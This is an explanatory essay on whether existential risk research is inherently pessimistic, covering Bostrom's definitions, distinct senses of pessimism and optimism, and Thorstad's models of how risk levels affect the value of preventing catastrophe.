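# Is studying existential risk pessimistic?

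## What is existential risk research, and in what senses could it be pessimistic?

Existential risk research is the study of events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The hazards include nuclear war, asteroid impacts, natural and engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence. Researchers ask how likely each one is, how it could lead to disaster, and what could prevent it. The field draws on philosophy, the natural sciences, disaster studies and public policy. The first research centres dedicated to it opened in the 2000s.

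Existential risk research has a reputation for pessimism. Critics call it gloomy, fatalistic or hostile to technology. Many researchers in the field reply that they took up the subject because they think the future could be very good. The two sides often mean different things by "pessimistic", and distinguishing those meanings resolves much of the disagreement, though not all of it.

### Definitions

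The standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which describes an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An existential catastrophe is that outcome when it happens. Bostrom arrived at the category by sorting risks according to how many people they affect and how badly. A car theft is personal and endurable, while a fatal crash is personal and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable, because people can live through it or find ways to cope. Existential risks are global and terminal, meaning that humanity would not recover.

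This sets the bar very high. Bostrom classed a conventional world war, and even a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years, as endurable because humanity could eventually recover. He also described the worst disasters of recorded history as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that the bar is unnecessarily high and puts historical violence on a planetary scale in a lesser class. Bostrom did write that such events would be horrible. His grid ranks disasters by whether they are permanent, so it is a poor guide to how much people suffer.

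Extinction risk is the part of existential risk that concerns human extinction. The rest consists of catastrophes that humanity survives, and the usual example is permanent totalitarian rule. Bostrom imagined an intolerant world government that is stable enough never to fall and that permits only a small part of the good things its subjects could otherwise have had. Nobody need die early in such a world, but its people permanently lose the chance of anything better. The *Frequently Asked Questions* of the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom founded, likens this kind of outcome to a life sentence in prison for an individual. It adds that the end of *Homo sapiens* might not be a catastrophe if humans evolved into or gave way to successors whose lives were just as good. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) likewise states that extinction is neither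 necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe.

One more term does a lot of work in the field. The expected value of an action is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all the outcomes. A one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 people therefore has an expected value of 100 lives. The calculation gives great weight to improbable events when the stakes are large enough. The Future of Humanity Institute supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, which makes room for about 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. Lowering the probability of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. (The institute puts the figure at ten billion, which does not follow from its own premises.)

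### Bostrom's paper and its stated purpose

People worried about the end of humanity long before Bostrom's 2002 paper. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, trace the worry from Byron and Mary Shelley through the physicists who campaigned against nuclear weapons to Carl Sagan, the astronomer who warned the public in the 1980s that soot from burning cities could cause a "nuclear winter". They credit the philosopher John Leslie and the cosmologist Martin Rees with helping to lay the field's foundations. But they date existential risk studies as a unified field to Bostrom's paper, because he considered all the threats together and asked what would stop humanity from fulfilling its potential. Earlier writers had mostly studied one threat at a time and had concentrated on extinction and collapse.

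According to Beard and Torres, the first existential risk researchers were largely transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits. These researchers looked forward to nanotechnology, genetic engineering and machine intelligence, and noticed the possible harms in the late 1990s while considering the benefits. Beard and Torres think transhumanism narrowed the field and put outsiders off, so they had no motive to flatter it with a hopeful origin story.

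Bostrom remarked on how little systematic work anyone had done on existential risk, and suggested this was partly because people are averse to thinking seriously about something depressing. He then wrote that the point was "not to wallow in gloom and doom" but to examine the possible disasters soberly, so that people could work out how to make their own survival more likely. He had used nearly the same words, with "welter" in place of "wallow", when he announced a first version of the paper to other technology enthusiasts in Foresight Institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*.

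Parts of Bostrom's paper are grim, whatever its stated purpose. He thought it would be misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25%, and said the best estimate might be considerably higher. He also called one of his conclusions "pessimistic". It came from an argument about computer simulations that he thought ruled out many of the good futures people might otherwise expect. But the last part of the paper consists almost entirely of recommendations, such as searching for asteroids on a collision course, promoting vaccines and antiviral drugs, and reducing the danger of nuclear war.

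One of those recommendations is a rule Bostrom named maxipok. The rule is to do whatever gives humanity the best chance of an "okay outcome", meaning any future without an existential disaster. He offered it as a rule of thumb for people acting out of concern for humanity as a whole, and he accepted that there are other moral aims.

Bostrom also distinguished maxipok from maximin, which looks like the natural rule for a pessimist because it says to choose the act with the best worst-case outcome. Nobody can reduce the risk of extinction to zero. Bostrom's example is a disturbance of the vacuum, set off in a remote galaxy a billion years ago and already on its way here. The worst case therefore includes extinction whatever anyone does, so a follower of maximin should pick whatever is most enjoyable on the assumption that the end is near. Bostrom concluded that by this rule "we should all start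 partying as if there were no tomorrow". Under maxipok, people should instead try to reduce the risk, because any improvement in the odds counts.

One weakness of maxipok is that it judges actions only by whether they make catastrophe less likely, and not by how good the future is if catastrophe is avoided. MacAskill and Assadi give a made-up example in which terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity, making the future 5% worse at every later time. If surviving without that government is worth 100 units, then refusing it has an expected value of 99 and accepting it has an expected value of 95. Under maxipok, we should still accept it. Bostrom defends the rule on the grounds that likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good ones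 and very bad ones, so cases like this seldom arise. MacAskill and Assadi doubt this. A rule like maxipok can make the field look as though it aims only to avoid the worst, and some researchers now pair existential risk with "existential hope", the chance of a large change for the better.

### Is the topic gloomy?

The Future of Humanity Institute's list of questions includes "Isn't this a very gloomy topic?" The institute answers "Perhaps", but points out that researchers, politicians and philanthropists work hard on many other gloomy topics, such as war, famine and disease. These topics are depressing from one point of view but uplifting from another, because progress on them would greatly increase human happiness. The institute sees existential risk in a similar way. It concedes that thinking about catastrophe "might be a downer", but says that thinking about how to help create a wonderful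 future can be highly motivating.

In its answer, the institute also denies that gloom explains why so few people have worked on the problem, and suggests instead that the topic seems silly or impersonal. It can seem silly because no existential catastrophe has ever happened, the biggest risks are speculative, and cranks and doom-mongers took up the subject before there was a tradition of serious scholars and prestigious institutions to give it credibility. It can seem impersonal because it has no identifiable victims and is nobody's particular responsibility. In 2002, by contrast, Bostrom partly blamed people's aversion to a depressing subject. Neither he nor the institute offers data, and the institute qualifies its explanation with "probably".

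The comparison with disease answers the crudest form of the complaint. Studying ways the world could end does not by itself make someone a pessimist, just as studying tumours does not make a doctor one.

The hopeful part of the comparison with doctors is weaker. Doctors have seen patients recover, and they know which treatments work because they could count the failures of earlier ones. Existential risk researchers have no such record. The first special difficulty Bostrom lists in *Existential Risks* is that trial and error cannot work, since a single error would leave no chance to try again. Success is also hard to recognise, because a world in which a policy prevented catastrophe looks much like one that was never in danger. Even humanity's long survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because observers can only find themselves on a planet where life has survived, however bad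 the odds were.

Existential risk researchers can see some successes that partly substitute for finding a cure. Before the first atomic test, some people feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and physicists now know that it could not have. Astronomers can search for dangerous asteroids and rule them out one by one. Stocks of antidotes and plans for emergency quarantine might one day help against an extreme pandemic, and they would also help contain ordinary epidemics, so people who work on them can see some results within a career. Beard and Torres report that Mikhail Gorbachev told Ronald Reagan in 1988 that Sagan had been a major influence on ending nuclear proliferation. That could encourage a campaigner against nuclear war, though it was a statesman's compliment and not a measurement of Sagan's effect.

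The absence of victims can make existential risk research less rewarding, but also less distressing. Bostrom observed that reducing existential risk brings "less of a feel-good dividend" than other good works, since no living creature is yet suffering from the disaster and nobody writes to say thank you. But researchers also don't have to witness suffering, as people working in hospitals and famine camps do. An analogy can't show which of these matters more to a person's mood.

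### Five meanings of the charge

Someone who calls the study of existential risk pessimistic may be making any of five accusations.

- Pessimism about risk is the belief that the probability of existential catastrophe is high.
- Pessimism about value is the belief that the future will be bad, or not worth having, even if humanity survives.
- Pessimism about technology is the belief that new technology in general does more harm than good. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen seems to have something like this in mind when he attacks talk of existential risk in his techno-optimist manifesto of 2023.
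- Fatalism is the belief that nothing people do will change whether catastrophe comes.
- Gloom is a low or anxious mood. Unlike the other four, it is not a belief about anything.

These are logically independent, and people combine them in different ways. The philosopher Toby Ord is the clearest example, since he thinks catastrophe is alarmingly likely but also preventable, and that the future beyond it could be splendid. 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* reports his estimate that humanity has a 1 in 6 chance of destruction this century, and his view that the long-term future could be better than almost anyone believes. He told the Future of Life Institute in an interview that he was "really optimistic about the future we could have" if humanity survives the risks it faces. In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves*, he says that the vision of a vast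 and wonderful future inspires him to think about the dangers.

Whether an estimate of 1 in 6 makes him a pessimist about risk depends on what one expected. It is far higher than the risk most people would accept on a flight, but it leaves a 5 in 6 chance that humanity gets through the century. It is also less bleak than the estimate by Rees, who gave civilisation roughly even odds in 2003. The Future of Humanity Institute described estimates of 10–20% for the century as fairly typical among people who had examined the question, and stressed that they rest heavily on subjective judgement.

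Someone can also be pessimistic about the value of existence while thinking extinction unlikely. Arthur Schopenhauer argued that it would be better not to exist, and a follower of his could think extinction very unlikely and be sorry about it. Bostrom accepted that, if Schopenhauer were right, human extinction would not count as an existential disaster under his own definitions. In listing extinction scenarios, Bostrom assumed that being alive is not worse than not existing. A thorough pessimist about value would have little reason to do existential risk research, at least on extinction.

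Fatalism also differs from pessimism about risk, since a person could be fatalistic about one disaster and hopeful about another while thinking both are unlikely. Nobody could stop the disturbance from a remote galaxy, but physicists have no particular reason to expect it. An asteroid impact is also very improbable, but Bostrom thought there was a good chance of diverting a large asteroid if astronomers saw it coming in time.

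Bostrom held that the greatest risks of the next century or two come from advanced technology, but that "we should not blame civilization or technology" for them. He reasoned that a permanent failure to develop technology would itself be an existential disaster, so humanity has no chance of avoiding one without technology. That conclusion follows partly from how he defined the term, as he acknowledged, and a reader who does not share his idea of human potential need not accept it. But it shows that he did not think technology in general does more harm than good.

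Mood is the loosest of the five senses of pessimism. The title of IAI's interview with Bostrom, *A Frightened Optimist On The Future of Humanity*, combines an anxious feeling with a hopeful belief, and the two don't contradict each other. But logically independent senses can still be linked psychologically. Someone who comes to believe that catastrophe is likely may become dejected, and then come to believe that nothing will help.

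### Two distinctions between kinds of optimism

"Optimism" also has more than one sense, and two writers from outside the field have drawn useful distinctions. The economist Paul Romer drew his after someone at a conference asked how an upbeat paper on natural resources could be reconciled with the danger of climate change. *Conditional Optimism* (Romer, 2016) compares complacent optimism to the feeling of a child waiting for presents. A conditional optimist is more like a child who wants to build a treehouse and thinks that, with some wood and nails and help from other children, the result could be very good.

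Romer bases the distinction on the theory of economic growth. Over two centuries, the amount of natural resources the world extracted each year grew greatly, yet their prices showed no long-run tendency to rise, because people kept finding better ways to extract them. Romer argues that this kind of progress happens because people respond to incentives, even though it can seem automatic, and that bad incentives will produce harmful inventions as readily as good ones produce useful inventions. For the climate, he proposed a tax on greenhouse gases that starts very low and rises steadily, so that inventors immediately begin looking for ways to avoid it. He argued that if governments adopt such policies, people can end extreme poverty and also reduce the harm to nature. Conditional optimism makes policy more important because the good outcome depends on it, and Romer sees "no logical connection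 between optimism and complacency".

Ord's position has the same form, since he holds that the future will be excellent if humanity survives and that survival depends on what people do. Both sides of the dispute use the distinction. Pinker (2018), who is among the best-known critics of talk about existential risk, adopts it from Romer in *Enlightenment now*.

Jason Crawford, an essayist on the history of progress, divides the subject differently in *Descriptive vs. prescriptive optimism*, on the blog The Roots of Progress. Descriptive optimism is the expectation that things will go well. Crawford's varies from case to case; he was mildly optimistic about efforts against the coronavirus and fairly pessimistic about American politics. Prescriptive optimism is the decision to work for a good outcome, whatever the odds. A person can have prescriptive optimism without descriptive optimism, which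 Crawford thinks calls for grit and a fighting spirit. He finds that spirit in the motto "pessimism of the intellect, optimism of the will", which goes back to the French novelist Romain Rolland and the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci.

The two distinctions are similar, but Romer's conditional optimism is a claim that could turn out to be false. If the wood and nails are no use, or the tax does not change what inventors do, the conditional optimist was mistaken. This claim is the direct opposite of fatalism. Crawford's prescriptive optimism is a choice, so no evidence can refute it. That also makes it a weak answer to the charge of pessimism. Anyone who works to prevent catastrophe has already decided to try, and so is a prescriptive optimist by definition, even if they privately think the cause is nearly hopeless.

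### What "inherently" would require

The study of existential risk is inherently pessimistic only if its subject or methods force at least one of the five attitudes on whoever takes it up. It would be easy to find pessimists in the field, but their presence would not establish this. Nor would a survey showing that researchers give higher estimates of danger than other people, because worried people may be more likely to join the field. Testing the claim requires comparing the same person before and after taking up the study, or examining which attitudes the methods allow and which they rule out.

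For pessimism about risk, the strict version of the claim would require methods that can only raise estimates. The field has at least one candidate, the doomsday argument, which Leslie defended at length. It assumes that people can think of themselves as a random sample from all the humans who will ever live. On that assumption, they are unlikely to come very near the beginning, so the total is probably smaller than they had supposed and extinction is probably nearer. The argument raises the probability of early extinction whatever one believed beforehand. But a researcher can reject it, and Bostrom argued that some of the conditions it needs do not hold for humanity.

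Other methods can bring an estimate down. The worry about igniting the atmosphere disappeared when physicists examined it, and Bostrom left supernovae, solar flares and supervolcanoes off his list of ways to go extinct because he judged them too unlikely. These examples refute the idea that studying a hazard must make it look worse. A critic could still make the milder complaint that the field's habits tend to push its estimates up.

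The other four attitudes need different tests. Pessimism about value or about technology would be inherent in the research only if the research depended on it as a premise. Fatalism fits poorly with a field that recommends countermeasures, though a person could conclude from the research that the countermeasures will fail. Whether the research makes people gloomy is a question for psychologists, and gloom would be inherent only if it affected nearly everyone who spends time on the subject, including cheerful people.

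## Does the case for preventing catastrophe depend on a hopeful view of the future?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that believing existential risk is high can make preventing it less valuable, because a species in constant danger has only a short future to protect. Similarly, a household that floods every few years has more reason to buy sandbags than one on a hill, but they are a poor purchase if next year's flood will ruin whatever they save this year. People who want governments to spend more on prevention often begin with high estimates of existential risk, such as Ord's 1 in 6 or Rees's even odds, which seem to strengthen the case for it.

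Thorstad examines two claims that often go together. The first, which he calls existential risk pessimism, is that the risk this century is very high, say 20%. The second, the astronomical value thesis, is that the best available ways of reducing existential risk have astronomical value, which would put them far ahead of work on poverty or global health. Thorstad objects to his opponents' arithmetic but grants their ethical assumptions. He judges actions by expected value, gives future lives as much weight as present ones, and accepts that additional good lives make the world better.

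### Surviving one more century

The argument starts from a simple model. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an earlier version of the paper, credits it to Ord and to Thomas Adamczewski. It assumes that every century humanity survives has the same value, v, and that every century carries the same risk of existential catastrophe, r. It also treats every existential catastrophe as extinction, so nothing of value comes afterwards. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)<sup>2</sup>, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

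v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)<sup>2</sup> + v(1 − r)<sup>3</sup> + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth as much as four centuries of human life, and at 0.1% it is worth as much as 999 centuries.

Now suppose that someone can cut this century's risk by a fraction f, without affecting the risk in later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival would bring the value of this century, v, plus the value of the future after it, v(1 − r)/r, and these add up to v/r. Multiplying the extra chance by the prize gives

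f × r × v/r = fv.

Halving the risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low, because the level of risk cancels out. For a pessimist who puts the risk at 20%, halving it adds ten percentage points to the chance of getting a future worth 5v. If the risk is 2%, halving it adds only one percentage point, but the future is then worth 50v. In both cases the gain is 0.5v, the value of half a century of human life.

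The result also limits how valuable prevention can be. Even an action that removed all of this century's risk would be worth only v, the value of one century. That is a lot by ordinary standards, since v includes the lives of billions of people, but it is not astronomical. Thorstad gives the example of an action that lowers this century's risk by one trillionth. It would be worth a trillionth of v, and lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

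### Changing the assumptions

Comparing reductions of the same number of percentage points, rather than the same proportion, weakens the pessimist's case further. A pessimist could argue that this comparison is fairer, because halving a risk of 20% is a bigger achievement than halving a risk of 2%. But if f now stands for the amount subtracted from the risk, the value of the action is fv/r, which falls as the risk rises. Removing a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.5v when the risk is 0.2%, but only 0.005v when it is 20%. In practice, removing a tenth of a point may cost much less when the risk is large and neglected than when it is small. The formula leaves out costs, so it doesn't show which reduction is more cost-effective.

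One could also object that later centuries may be worth more than this one, because more people will be alive and their lives will be longer and better. Thorstad tries several rates of growth in value. The tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first under linear growth, a hundred times as much under quadratic growth, and a thousand times as much under cubic growth. Cubic growth might describe a civilisation that expands into space in every direction at a fixed speed. The table gives his results for a 10% cut in this century's risk, with the constant-value case added for comparison.

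| Growth in value | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% | r = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | about 5 million v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | about 75 million v | about 75 billion v |

Growth in value makes prevention more valuable at every level of risk, but the increase is far larger for people who think the risk is low. Under quadratic growth, someone who puts the risk at 0.2% should value the same proportional cut in risk about 10,000 times as highly as someone who puts it at 20%. The faster value grows, the wider this gap becomes.

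Faster growth in value could still make preventing catastrophe very valuable, even if risk stays high. If value grows exponentially by at least a quarter each century, or about 0.2% a year, the expected value of the future is infinite even with a permanent risk of 20%. Thorstad considers endless exponential growth implausible. He calculates that if income per person kept growing at 2.1% a year, it would pass 10<sup>100</sup> dollars within 110 centuries. A single large jump in value is harder to dismiss. If every century after this one were worth a thousand times as much, a 10% cut in risk would be worth about 80v, even at a constant risk of 20%. But anyone making this argument would have to be optimistic enough to expect a sudden and enormous improvement in human fortunes.

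Thorstad also considers actions that reduce the risk r in every future century by a fraction f. Their value is v/r × f/(1 − f). At a risk of 20%, a 10% cut is worth five-ninths of v, and even a 90% cut is worth only 45v. Eliminating the risk permanently would have infinite value, but Thorstad knows of no proposal that could do it. Institutions founded today might plausibly last for several centuries. But removing all risk for N centuries is worth only Nv, so an institution would have to last an extremely long time for its value to be astronomical.

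### The time of perils

In the simple model, r is the risk in this century and in every later one. If the risk is instead q this century and r in each later century, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f × q × v/r. This value rises with q and falls with r, so only pessimism about later centuries weakens the case for prevention. With a risk of 20% both now and later, a 10% cut is worth 0.1v. With 20% now and 0.01% later, it is worth 200v.

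The estimates by Ord and Rees cover only this century, so they don't commit either man to thinking that the danger will last. Many people who give high estimates believe the time of perils hypothesis, the view that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. The phrase "time of perils" comes from Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations on many worlds acquiring the power to destroy themselves. Some learn to limit its use and survive the dangerous period, while others perish.

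Suppose that the perilous period lasts N centuries, including this one, with a risk of r in each, and that the risk then falls permanently to s. Thorstad shows that cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)<sup>N</sup>] + fr(1 − r)<sup>N − 1</sup> × v(1 − s)/s.

The term before the plus sign is the benefit during the perilous period, which cannot exceed v. The term after it is the benefit from reaching safety, which equals the extra chance of surviving this century, fr, times the chance of surviving the remaining perilous centuries, times the value of the safe future.

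If existential risk is 20% per century during the perilous period and 0.01% per century afterward, humanity could expect to last about a million years once it reached safety. That future would be worth 9,999v, where v is the value of one century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, adds two percentage points to the chance of surviving it. If only one more perilous century follows, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving that as well, so the cut adds 1.6 percentage points to the chance of reaching safety and is worth about 160v. If the perilous period lasts twenty centuries, humanity has only about a 1.4% chance of surviving the other nineteen, and the same cut is worth about 3v.

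| Later risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

(In one sentence Thorstad attaches the figure of 160 centuries to a later risk of 0.1%, but his formula and table give it for 0.01%.)

Thorstad compares this to a person who faces a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend and a long, happy life will probably follow, it makes sense to spend a lot on surviving the weekend. If it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they would do better to enjoy the time they have left.

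The astronomical value of preventing catastrophe depends on optimism about the future: the perilous period must be short, and the risk afterward must be very low. If both conditions hold, a higher estimate of present risk strengthens the case for prevention, up to a point. The benefit from reaching safety is greatest when the risk per century is 1/N, where N is the number of centuries the perilous period lasts. If the period lasts two centuries, raising the risk makes prevention more valuable until the risk reaches 50% per century. If it lasts twenty, raising the risk above 5% per century makes prevention less valuable.

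Vanderbilt University, where Thorstad teaches, concludes in its summary of the paper that people who care about prevention "would do well to stop trying to convince people that risks are already high", because such arguments help their opponents. This is good advice for people who expect the danger to last, but not for those who expect it to end in a century or two.

A similar hopeful assumption underlies the calculation that lowering the probability of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point saves 100 million future lives. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out that the probability in this calculation is the chance of extinction at any time in the next ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk must average no more than about two in a million per century. That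 is around 100,000 times lower than the 15–20% that many researchers estimate for this century. A reduction that sounds tiny may therefore require almost complete safety for a billion years. A small reduction this century would be enough if the danger were already certain to pass, but then the calculation takes the time of perils for granted.

### Will the danger pass?

Thorstad doubts that existential risk will fall. Pessimists think the risk is high because new technology has given humanity the means to destroy itself. Future technology will probably be more powerful still, so by the same reasoning the risk should rise. To resist this conclusion, pessimists need to explain how people will quickly and thoroughly learn to manage the new dangers.

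Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord compares humanity to a young person who could grow into virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that neither writer explains why this should happen soon or why it would make the risk fall so far. Unity would help, he argues, because a government that counts only the harm to its own citizens has less reason to prevent a global catastrophe. But uniting everyone under one government would multiply the number of people counted by only twenty for a country with 5% of the world's population, and by less than seven for India or China, which each hold more than 15%. Pessimists need the risk to fall by a factor of hundreds or thousands. He also doubts that voters would put up with a government much more patient than they are.

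The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner gave a more precise reason for hope in 2020. In his growth model, consumption raises existential risk and spending on safety lowers it. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should devote more labour and research to safety. Under certain conditions, the risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero, so humanity has a real chance of surviving for billions of years. Economists have proposed a similar curve for pollution, which may worsen as a country industrialises and improve once it is rich.

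Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but he has two main doubts. The first is that most pessimists worry about technologies such as engineered pathogens, whose danger does not come from people consuming too much. Safety research can also create risks. He cites Ord's view that developing ways to deflect asteroids would be a bad idea, since people could also use them to send an asteroid towards the Earth. The second is that Aschenbrenner's result describes what societies would do if they allocated their resources optimally, but each country would prefer others to pay for global safety, and politicians think about the next election. Pessimists themselves complain that the world spends far too little on prevention.

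Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are very unlikely to devastate two worlds in quick succession. But Ord puts the existential risk from natural causes at only 1 in 10,000 over the next century. Most of the 1 in 6 total risk he estimates comes from human activity, and a group capable of killing everyone on Earth with a pathogen could probably carry it to Mars as well. Colonies around distant stars would have years of warning, but people will not build them for many millennia.

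Thorstad does not examine the argument that advanced AI might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. He explains in a footnote that it raises too many further questions. In a forum post with the same title as his 2022 paper, he limits his doubts to arguments "which do not appeal to AI".

This is a large omission, because AI accounts for ten percentage points of Ord's 1 in 6. People who share Ord's view mostly fear AI, and they can see its danger as a transition that humanity either survives or doesn't. If humanity survives, its biggest risk may be behind it, and it will have powerful new tools for dealing with the others. But those tools would have to keep the total risk, including any risks they create, very low for thousands of centuries. An entity strong enough to prevent every catastrophe could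 also impose a permanent tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

Another reply does not depend on AI. Humans have survived for around 300,000 years, so the risk per century must have been low for most of that time. Anyone who thinks it has jumped to 20% already believes something surprising happened, and a fall in the risk would not obviously be more surprising than dozens of centuries at 20%. This weakens Thorstad's argument only slightly, because the danger comes from knowledge that people are unlikely to lose, and the long safe period before they had it is little evidence about what happens afterwards.

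The more important reply is that the time of perils does not have to be likely. Suppose someone gives only a 10% probability to the favourable case in which a cut in risk is worth 160v, and otherwise expects a constant risk of 20%. The expected value of the cut is still about 16v, 160 times what the simple model gives. Thorstad finds the arguments for the time of perils inconclusive, but inconclusive arguments can still leave a 10% chance that their conclusion is true. The expected value would fall to about v only if that chance were below 1%.

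On this reply, the argument requires only the hope that a long, safe future has some real chance, so a person can expect humanity to fail and still value prevention very highly. But as that chance gets smaller, the case for prevention comes to depend on an improbable but enormous reward, and many people distrust such reasoning.

### Prevention without astronomical stakes

Prevention can be worth paying for without being astronomically valuable. Thorstad accepts that some measures may be so cost-effective that their benefits to people alive today justify them. One of his calculations shows how far apart these two standards can be. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its current level. They assumed that humanity would otherwise continue for a million years with a population of ten billion. Under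 one of their three risk estimates, each year of life saved would cost between $18 and $50. When Thorstad assumed that other dangers bring the total risk to 20% per century, the cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000.

A donor who can save a year of life for about $100 through the best global health charities has little reason to pay that much. But many governments value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars, so it would still be good value for them.

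Shulman and Thornley argue for prevention by this more ordinary standard in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Combining Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war gives a risk of about 17% over the next century. If the risk is the same in every decade, Americans alive today have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years.

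Shulman and Thornley propose measures such as developing prototype vaccines, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, strengthening treaties on biological and nuclear weapons, and funding research on AI safety. They expect the whole set to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

They then value this reduction in the way the US government values road safety. Five billion people would be at least five-ninths of the world's population, so lowering the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves about 181,500 lives in expectation. The US Department of Transportation's lowest value for saving one life is $7 million, so the total benefit is $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting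 at 7% a year for ten years. About 80% of the American life-years saved would belong to people alive today. Counting only those people, the benefit is still about $517 billion, so the measures pass the test "even if future generations do not matter at all".

The argument's weak point is its claim that the measures would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend this figure by imagining a thousand worlds that fit the evidence about our own, and say the measures would plausibly prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one of them. They consider 0.5 points a better estimate. But no one has measured either figure, and on their cautious assumptions the measures must reduce the risk by about 0.06 points to justify a cost of $400 billion. Someone who thinks the total risk this decade is lower than that should reject the argument, since no measure can remove more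 risk than there is. The argument therefore depends on some pessimism, but only about risk in the near future, and it doesn't require the danger to pass later.

Their case for preventing pandemics needs less guesswork. They cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and pandemics of that severity have occurred about once a century. Lowering the annual chance of another by a fifth, or 0.2 percentage points, would be worth $32 billion a year. That benefit would exceed what they expect the measures to cost, even if the measures did nothing to reduce the risk of extinction.

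Shulman and Thornley also think that governments should not base policy on the astronomical stakes of losing future generations. If that loss outweighed everything else, a government would have to impose heavy costs on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies of people trained to rebuild civilisation. Voters would not accept this. Shulman and Thornley expect a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis to reduce existential risk by almost as much, because the world has neglected so many cheap measures.

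### If the future is bad

Thorstad's formulas all assume that v, the value of a century of human existence, is positive. Someone pessimistic about value may think it is zero or negative. If it is negative, helping humanity reach a safe future does harm, and the harm grows the longer humanity lasts, so optimism about survival makes prevention look worse. With a short time of perils, for example, a benefit worth 160 centuries becomes a loss of the same size.

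The philosopher David Benatar has given the best-known argument that no life is worth starting. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he argues that the absence of pain is good even if no one exists to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone misses it. On this view, a person who never exists avoids all the pain of life and misses nothing. Benatar concludes that coming into existence is always a harm, even for people who are glad to be alive, and that it would be better if humanity died out.

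Benatar distinguishes lives worth continuing from lives worth starting. He thinks death harms people who already exist, so he would prefer humanity to die out because people stop having children. A nuclear war would kill billions of people who have an interest in staying alive, so someone who accepts his view has good reason to oppose it. But many people reject the asymmetry. If the happiness of a possible person gives no reason to create them, it may seem odd that their suffering gives a reason not to.

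Other pessimists about value accept that most lives are good, but fear that the future will contain suffering on a vast scale. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz first consider what would happen if humanity spread into space with its present habits. They judge that most human lives are worth living, that the average life on a factory farm is not, and that the lives of wild animals may be bad on balance. The future came out as good when they weighted each animal's welfare by its number of neurons, but as bad when they used the square root of that number, which gives small animals more weight. They conclude that extrapolating from the present does not settle whether the future will be good.

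One argument for a hopeful view of the future is based on the motives of whoever will control it. Future people and their successors will probably care about some of the things we would value after careful reflection, or about things we consider neutral. They are very unlikely to value exactly what we think is bad. Almost no one wants suffering for its own sake, while many people want others to be happy. So if future people and their successors can shape the world as they wish, the results should be good on average.

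Factory farming shows how this could go wrong. Farmers do not want animals to suffer, but people like to eat meat, and technology made it cheap to produce in ways that cause enormous suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz use the same example to show that powerful tools can do harm as a side effect. Powerful beings could therefore create new kinds of victims, perhaps including artificial minds, even if they are indifferent rather than cruel.

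The answer also depends on how suffering compares with happiness. Some people believe that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. For them, a future could contain far more joy than misery and still be worse than an empty universe. They point out that if happiness can cancel out suffering, a world full of people in torment could be better than a paradise, as long as it also contained enough lives barely worth living. That is hard to accept, but so is the idea that one person's agony could outweigh the happiness of any number of others. Philosophers have not found a theory of population ethics that avoids every such conclusion.

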